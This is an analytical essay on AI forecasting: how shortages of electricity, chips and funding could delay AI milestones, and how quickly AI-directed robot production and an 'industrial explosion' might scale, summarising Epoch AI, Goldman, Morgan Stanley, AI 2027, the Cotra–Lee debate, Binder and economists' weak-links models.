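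A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. A site with a million of them needs at least a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the United States, a new power project typically takes about five years from applying for a grid connection to operating commercially, according to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026). Buyers also commonly wait years for the large transformers that data centres need to lower the voltage of the incoming supply, and for the gas turbines that some developers install to avoid waiting for the grid.

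Data centres are built faster. Epoch AI tracks large sites and measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to its records, Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had no computing power in February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s that October. Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million by July 2026. Meta's larger Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million in January 2028, about three years after it first appears in the records. The computers come last, and Amazon's managers have said that it typically buys servers a few months before a data centre opens.

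Electricity often takes the longest to obtain, so a company that has chips and a building may still lack the power to run the chips.

### The delays of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs warned that energy bottlenecks would stall the AI race. One of its bankers called power "probably the forever bottleneck". Mills reports that, by the bank's figures, about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American power and storage projects were waiting for grid connections, more than twice the capacity already installed. Developers had also cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January, 76 of them because of local opposition.

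Speakers at SEMICON West, a chip-industry conference held the same month, gave a broader list of obstacles: power and the grid, construction speed, immature technologies and the pressure of funding so much capital spending (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). Investment was still accelerating, but companies were having trouble turning it into working computers.

The funding problem is fairly new. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference by borrowing or using savings. Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026. Lenders could therefore slow construction even at sites that have power.

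Many announced data centres are behind schedule. Bryant's *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) cites the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. Even the quickest sites take several months to build, so most of those projects will not be finished in 2026. More delays are likely because first-time developers are responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Goldman that only 50% of planned capacity may materialise in the near term.

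These figures are good evidence of delay but poor evidence of how fast computing power will grow. Developers announce more than they expect to build, and some apply for power in several places. The queue for grid connections shows how inflated such plans can be, since nobody expects the country to triple its generating capacity in a few years. If companies had announced twice what they needed, building only half would not slow growth in computing power.

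Morgan Stanley's comparison is more useful because it is based on expected chip sales instead of announcements. Bryant reports that American developers face a shortfall through 2028 of about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. The bank's analysts also think manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them.

Developers have some ways around the shortage. They can generate power on site, and makers of the equipment have large backlogs of orders. They can also replace the old chips in existing data centres with new ones, as the research firm BloombergNEF suggests. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, so a site full of A100s could roughly triple its computing power without using more electricity. But companies would have to buy even more chips, and they can make this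 upgrade only once per chip generation.

### How fast is computing power growing?

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints that growth has since slowed further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this slowdown is statistically insignificant and may be a lull between generations of chips. Supply can also jump, as it did when the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026.

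The total stock of chips matters more to AI companies than one quarter's sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated earlier that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives a lower and more recent figure, with raw computing capacity growing 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, at 4.6-fold, mainly because newer chips are especially good at running finished models, which depends on things like memory as well as raw speed. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

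These estimates are fairly good evidence against the worry about chip factories and memory, since supply has more than doubled every year despite shortages. But the estimates count all chips sold, including any sitting in warehouses, so they don't show whether there is enough electricity to run them. Rapid chip sales are also part of the reason for the power shortfall that Morgan Stanley forecasts.

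The shortfall is smaller than it sounds when expressed as time. If a third of all chips had no power, the computing power in use would be two-thirds of what it would otherwise have been. At 2.5-fold growth a year, making up that difference takes:

12 × ln(1.5) / ln(2.5) ≈ 5 months

The real lag should be shorter, because the chips already running in 2026 have power. A shortfall that keeps widening is much more serious than one that stays at a third, because it lowers the growth rate instead of causing a one-time delay.

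Goldman's forecast gives a rough idea of that growth rate. The bank expects data centres' power demand worldwide to rise 170% between 2025 and 2030. If AI used a quarter of the 2025 total and all the growth goes to AI, then for every 100 units of electricity data centres used in 2025, AI's use would rise from 25 units to 195 by 2030, or about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that chips get 30–40% more efficient each year, so AI's computing power would grow about twofold a year. That is slower than 2.5-fold, but it would still mean about 32 times as much computing power after five years.

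The largest data centres already show one sign of a pause. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the schedule Epoch AI published in June shows no new record between July 2026 and October 2027. The next record-holder, Google's Goodnight site, is due to have the equivalent of 2 million H100s, compared with about 4 million if the trend had continued. Total capacity should still grow during the gap, because at least three other sites were due to reach about a million each by the end of 2026, so the pause would matter only to a company that needs all its chips in one place.

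### Why the leading companies can outgrow the supply

The world's supply of computing power doesn't directly limit a company that uses a small part of it. Epoch AI reports that organizations other than the top laboratories hold much of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing was also rising about fourfold a year by late 2026, and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

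This can't continue for very long. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's AI computing power and quadruples it every year, while the world total grows 2.6-fold a year. The company would have half the total after 3.7 years, or after about two years if it started with 20%. Its growth would then have to fall towards that of the total, however much it was willing to pay. Leading companies can therefore postpone a general shortage past 2027, but probably not past 2030.

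AI companies also need chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company short of chips has to turn customers away, charge them more or take chips from research. Turning customers away would protect research but lose revenue that pays for the next data centre, so a shortage could slow research even at a company that gets more chips every quarter.

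### How much would a hardware slowdown delay a milestone?

Assume that hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and that algorithms become six times as efficient, so effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. Because the two contributions multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is on a log scale:

hardware's share = ln(2.5) / (ln(2.5) + ln(6)) ≈ 0.34

Hardware supplies about a third of the progress. Now take a milestone that is three years away at this pace. It needs 15³, or 3,375, times today's effective compute. If hardware growth stopped tomorrow and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, reaching that level would take:

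ln(3,375) / ln(6) ≈ 4.5 years

The milestone would slip by a year and a half. The new wait is the original wait divided by one minus hardware's share. This result depends on the assumption that algorithms improve sixfold a year. If they improve only threefold, hardware's share is 45% and the three-year wait becomes 5.5 years. If they improve tenfold, it becomes 4.2 years.

A complete stop is far more extreme than anything Goldman or Morgan Stanley predicts. If hardware growth instead slowed from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the milestone would arrive about three months late. A lasting one-third shortfall in computing power, with growth otherwise unchanged, would delay it by less than two months, because better algorithms would help make up the loss.

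### Why the true delay is probably longer

The calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but that progress depends on experiments that need compute, and companies may have kept it steady only by running more experiments each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. The table shows how that would affect the three-year milestone.

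| Algorithmic progress after hardware stops growing | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year, as before | 4.5 years |
| 3.8-fold a year (three-quarters of the pace on a log scale) | 6 years |
| 2.4-fold a year (half the pace on a log scale) | 9 years |

If the pace of algorithmic progress halves, a delay of a year and a half grows to six years. The length of the delay is therefore much more sensitive to how much algorithmic progress depends on hardware than to hardware's own share of AI progress, and nobody has measured that dependence well.

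Some algorithmic improvements also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who compared algorithms only at the larger size would credit the whole fourfold gain to the design, although most of it appeared only because companies could afford bigger runs. If hardware stopped growing, the gains from ideas like this would no longer increase with scale.

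Davidson thinks the effect is small for AI companies' own estimates, because the companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. That is plausible, but the argument applies less well to estimates by outsiders, who often compare models several years apart. Some of the sixfold improvement in the example could be this kind of gain, which would make the first row of the table too optimistic.

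The example leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the search for better algorithms. Progress could then rise above sixfold a year instead of falling. But the AI systems doing this research would also need chips, and thousands of them would compete with experiments and customers for the same supply.

### Anthropic's evidence that algorithms matter more

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

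That is small by current standards. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a site with 1.1 million of them could do 10²⁶ operations in under three days. Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than nine times Anthropic's figure. So at least one leading company has been improving its models with training runs far smaller than existing hardware allows, and a shortage of new data centres would not immediately stop it from training bigger ones.

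The claim covers most models but not necessarily the strongest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the claim. If they did, the best models still depended on larger training runs.

The claim also doesn't show that Anthropic could do without more chips. Its spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year while most of its training runs stayed fairly small, so much of the new capacity must have gone to other uses, such as running experiments and serving customers. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The evidence fits the idea that better algorithms produce most of the progress and that more chips help researchers find them. If so, the first premise of the physical-limits argument is wrong about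 training runs but may be right about research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was more confident that progress could continue without larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on his comments, reports that he thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Anthropic's past progress can't confirm this forecast, because the company's total computing power was rising throughout.

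### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's data seem at first to make an even stronger case against hardware limits. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51.

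Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would match the previous three years' improvement in about five months.

METR notes that ordinary scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown. These laws relate loss to effective compute C roughly as follows:

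loss = floor + A / C^α

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. If the loss suddenly starts falling faster, effective compute in pretraining has started to grow much faster.

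The change must have come from how OpenAI used its chips, because chip supply can't explain it. The company's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its loss hardly changed, and nothing suggests that its chip supply then began to grow seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. gw says that OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used hardware it already had for a series of larger runs. gw argues that people should prefer this explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

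The size of the break supports gw. A rough estimate can ignore the diminishing returns and assume that loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If OpenAI's effective compute in pretraining had been growing threefold a year before the break, a pace 7.1 times as fast on a log scale would mean about 2,400-fold growth a year, which is not believable. If it had been growing only 1.4-fold a year, the new pace would be about elevenfold, which is unremarkable. So the sevenfold figure probably reflects a slow earlier period as much as a fast recent one. Some of the recent pace also came from spare hardware, which a company can use up.

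The loss is an incomplete measure of capability anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the usual 15 points a year.

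The opposite has happened since February, with the loss falling sharply but no matching break in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss on a single next word would not capture. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the break in the loss may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

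The years before the break are more useful for forecasting dates than the break itself. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly with almost no gain in pretraining. This is strong evidence that one kind of progress can stall without stopping the rest. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue through a chip shortage, because the methods that took over, reasoning and reinforcement learning, also need many chips.

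### When the limits would matter

Companies will mostly build the AIs they release in 2027 using chips they already have and data centres that are open or nearly finished. A power station that is still waiting for a grid connection can't affect those AIs much. Not having it would matter around the end of the decade, when companies will want sites several times as large and the leading companies will no longer be able to grow by taking a bigger share of the total supply.

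The delay is also longer for more distant milestones. The table shows the delay if hardware growth slows immediately and permanently. It uses the same assumptions as before, with hardware growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold.

| Time to the milestone on the current trend | Hardware growth slows to 2-fold a year | Slows to 1.5-fold a year | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
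| 3 years | 3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 10 years | 11 months | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |

Even a complete stop would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher expected in late 2027 only until about the middle of 2028. The power and construction problems of autumn 2026 are much milder and would add perhaps a month or two. They are a poor reason to reject a 2027 forecast, and doubts about how much AI is speeding up research are a stronger one.

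A forecast for the 2030s should allow for much more delay. The first column of delays is probably the most realistic for the next few years, but the later entries in every column are too small if algorithmic progress slows along with hardware. Someone who expects a milestone in 2036 could reasonably add several years to the late end of the range in case electricity, borrowing or chip production limits growth to 1.5-fold a year. The early end should move much less, because AI may reach the milestone before any of those limits becomes severe.

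The main exception is a sudden loss of supply. One company makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a war or major earthquake there could bring hardware growth close to zero within months. Steady trends in chip sales don't reflect that risk, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately.

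## How fast could AI change the physical economy?

Shortages of chips and electricity would delay a milestone forecast for 2027 by perhaps a month or two, but reaching that milestone would mean only that capable AI exists. A company that built AI as good as top experts at every cognitive task would suddenly have a huge number of excellent engineers and managers, but no more mines, factories or robots than before. Some forecasters think AI would need only months to start producing robots in huge numbers, while others think it would need decades to run an economy without people.

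### The robot economy in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the one where developers race ahead, superintelligence exists by December 2027 and is transforming industry by mid-2028. The United States and China create special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and governments waive most regulation. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Their output would double in about a year even without trade with the human economy, and trade makes it double faster. Even in the slowdown ending, robots are commonplace by 2029.

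One argument about the doubling time compares a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars every five months. But the comparison leaves out the mills and mines that supply the steel, glass and battery materials, and a car factory can't make another factory. Five months is therefore more like a lower limit on the doubling time than an estimate.

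The other argument rests on the Second World War, when several countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that conversion in their scenario goes about five times faster than it did then, because a million superintelligences would manage it.

### Checking the wartime precedent

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand.

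| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x |

They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and might be making 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A million a month is 12 million a year, or 60 times as many. At the rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest in the table, 60-fold growth would take:

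ln(60) / ln(4.65) ≈ 2.7 years

If robot production grew as fast as wartime fighter plane production, it would take four years to reach a million robots a month. So wartime growth starting at the end of 2027 would reach that level in late 2030 or 2031. Dividing those times by five gives roughly six to ten months, which would meet the target in 2028. AI 2027's figure therefore depends much more on the factor of five than on the wartime comparison, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are very uncertain about that factor.

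The answer also depends on what counts as a robot, because the factories in the scenario make many kinds. In 2025 companies made about 570,000 robotic arms, and reaching 12 million from there would take two years at the fastest wartime growth rate. Companies also made 33 million wheeled robots, but most were vacuum cleaners.

Some delays would be hard to cut fivefold. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is below AI 2027's figure for two years earlier. But they assume that humans manage the expansion,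 and they leave out robots that help build other robots, so their range is probably too low for a world with superintelligence, though it isn't clear by how much.

### Scaling every input at once

The simplest form of the industrial objection comes from Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), which argues that nobody can scale up an advanced product without scaling up all its components. The essay replies to Aschenbrenner, who had imagined robot factories building more robot factories until they covered the Nevada desert. It accepts that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but argues that other robots would have to mine and carry the materials for the factories, and other factories would have to make those robots. Every step also involves plans, approvals and people. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for example, spent $20 million and several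 years just planning its next collider. The essay concludes that the robot revolution will take "decades at best".

The problem is real, but the essay doesn't show why solving it would take decades. How long it would take depends on how much of each input the world already makes. Denain and Rivière counted the parts in a humanoid robot and found that most are plentiful. For example, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

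The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Manufacturers make about 3 million of one type each year, and each humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer of that type goes to them. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, because each hand on Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the motorised parts that move it.

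Obtaining the inputs for the first few million robots would probably cause a delay of a few years. The case for a longer delay is stronger for billions of robots, because mines and power stations would also have to expand. Approvals could also slow construction. AI 2027 assumes that special economic zones remove the need for most of them. A government could do this if it wanted to, but the scenario requires two governments to do it within months.

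### Could AI survive without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, is about the most demanding physical milestone: AI that could keep running and growing if every human died. It would have to run the power stations, repair the machines, mine the quartz and turn it into new chips. Ajeya Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

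They disagree less about AI itself. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, but he doubts it would have enough good bodies to control.

Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does. Companies already make thousands of them a year, so better software could be put to use immediately. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, particularly the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

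Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports Cotra on this point. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that a skilled controller can do a lot with crude hands. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

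Lee's objection about durability is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once production is steady, the number of working robots is:

working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

If factories make a million robots a year, about 19,000 are working at any time if each lasts a week, and 10 million if each lasts ten years. Forecasts that count only production don't account for this difference.

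Lee's main example is Starship, whose robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he had written that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins have held them back. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

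Even durable robots may leave some work for people. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because that will usually be cheaper than a humanoid. The remaining tasks are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how quickly that number falls.

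The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The first reply is convincing for chip factories but less convincing for their thousands of suppliers, where the profit from automation is much smaller. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any physical job.

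Cotra's forecast also includes a route that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. It is very hard to predict when this could happen, and someone who dismisses this route should probably expect self-sufficient AI later than she does.

Lee makes a good case that self-sufficiency will come well after the cognitive abilities do, but a median of 50 years seems too long. If those abilities arrive within 10 years, that median would leave 40 years in which AI engineers at least as good as the best human engineers fail to make reliable robots for the remaining jobs. Human engineers developed Starship and Waymo with much weaker AI. Lee himself thinks that AI could run a whole society a decade or more earlier if enough people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions.

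### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. How reasonable that is depends on how quickly production doubles. Going from 10,000 humanoids a year to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes:

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

| Doubling time | Time needed | Growth per year |
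|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years | 16x |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 4x |
| 9 months | 10 years | 2.5x |
| 12 months | 13.3 years | 2x |
| 18 months | 20 years | 1.6x |

Lee's range matches doubling times of 9 to 18 months. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that rate because so few are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which people already buy for inspection and security work, doubles about every ten months.

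If production doubled every three months, its growth per year would be more than three times as fast as in the best wartime case. This would also be difficult to organise. If a factory takes six to nine months to build, production would grow four- to eightfold before it was finished, so companies would have to keep starting factories for several times their current output. They could do this only if they were very sure of future demand or had found a much faster way to build. A doubling time of six to twelve months is easier to defend, and production would then take 7 to 13 years to reach 100 million humanoids a year. Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI would require the fast end of that range, unless far fewer humanoids would be enough.

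### The industrial explosion

People who expect much faster growth argue that robots will eventually make robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate assumes that individual workers become about twice as productive, organisations become about three times as productive, and former office workers double the manual workforce. In the second, robots replace the workers and factories build more factories. The third relies on machines too small to see.

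Forethought expects these changes in the physical economy to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data about them. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots.

For the second stage, Forethought roughly estimates the first doubling time from American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector produced about half the value of its buildings and machines, so it would take about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI might reduce that to a year or less. Forethought expects growth to speed up later, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. It bases that limit partly on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are poor evidence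 about factories, which have to make thousands of different things.

Binder answers the Nautilus objection by including the inputs. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making aluminium, for example, takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making the machinery takes steel. Binder adds robots and computer chips as two more products, then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system can expand when it produces everything it uses. He finds that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays.

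Reinvestment makes such growth possible without new inventions. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could also make the workers, much more of their output could go towards expansion. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

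The robots would have to be cheap and durable. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Lee worries about robots that need factory repairs after a week. Such a robot would save about $5,000 in wages between repairs, so it would never pay for itself if each repair cost more than that.

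Annual doubling also wouldn't start as soon as AGI arrived. Binder models the transition from today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. In this model, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

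These calculations assume that machines can do all the work. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum repost of an interview with Binder, Moorhouse (2026) comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair. Binder has a strong answer to the claim that supply chains make fast growth impossible, but the tables can't show whether or when robots will be good enough to do the work.

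### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also examines how fast the energy supply could grow with better technology. The limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to make more of them.

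Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a minimal system that lasts only one year. It consists of batteries, power lines and very thin panels made from perovskites, a newer class of light-absorbing material. With lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories and move the materials, Binder finds that the system could double in about ten days to a month.

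This is far faster than anything AI 2027 shows for 2028, but it applies only to energy. If energy were free and production methods otherwise stayed the same, the maximum growth rate of Binder's automated economy would rise from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. These doubling times are shorter than the one year given above partly because they assume factories run at emergency rates. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might slow growth more than energy does, and finds them harder to analyse.

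The design also assumes decades of engineering advances, which AI would have to make first. Scaling it up to about five times today's energy use would exhaust the world's known caesium reserves, although Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium. The result is useful as a limit on what physics and chemistry allow, but not as a forecast of the first years after AGI.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies of this kind. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimate how long the work would take. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's solar design. It notes that engineering analysis has worked before. For example,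 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples, and the 41-year gap suggests that such studies are better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen.

### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth even with very good AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. With shares a for the importance of each task, output is:

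Y = (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If σ is one half, the formula simplifies to:

Y = 1 / Σ (aᵢ / Yᵢ)

If machines did a hundred times as much of nine out of ten equally important tasks, while people did the tenth at the old rate, total output would rise only to 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2 times its old level. Even with infinite machine output, it could never exceed 10 times that level. This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, applied to the whole economy.

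Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data and project it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, at which point the model breaks down.

Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft. Its weakest input is the history of which tasks machines have taken over. They measured this by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

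Binder argues against the weak-links view that workers who lose their jobs to machines can do the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before anyone ran short of workers, provided they could learn the work. But Jones and Tonetti's model also lets people move between tasks, and it still produces slow growth. The results differ because Binder starts his calculation when machines can already do everything, whereas Jones and Tonetti use past data to estimate how long that will take. A forecaster who expects AI to match top experts by 2028 is predicting a much sharper break with the past than Jones and Tonetti's faster case does. That forecaster would then need to decide how long physical tasks would remain weak links, which can't be determined from the paper's historical data.

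### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even AI and robots that work well may spread slowly. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people must learn new skills, organisations must change how they work, and regulators and customers want proof of safety, especially where mistakes can kill. This argument applies to offices as well as factories. A hospital might take years to trust an AI with patients even though the software needs no new building.

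Binder replies that adopting AGI would be more like hiring skilled workers than installing a new kind of machine, because AGI could learn how an organisation already works. He adds that companies and countries that refused to use it would fall behind those that did use it. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI might come in 2030 or 2050.

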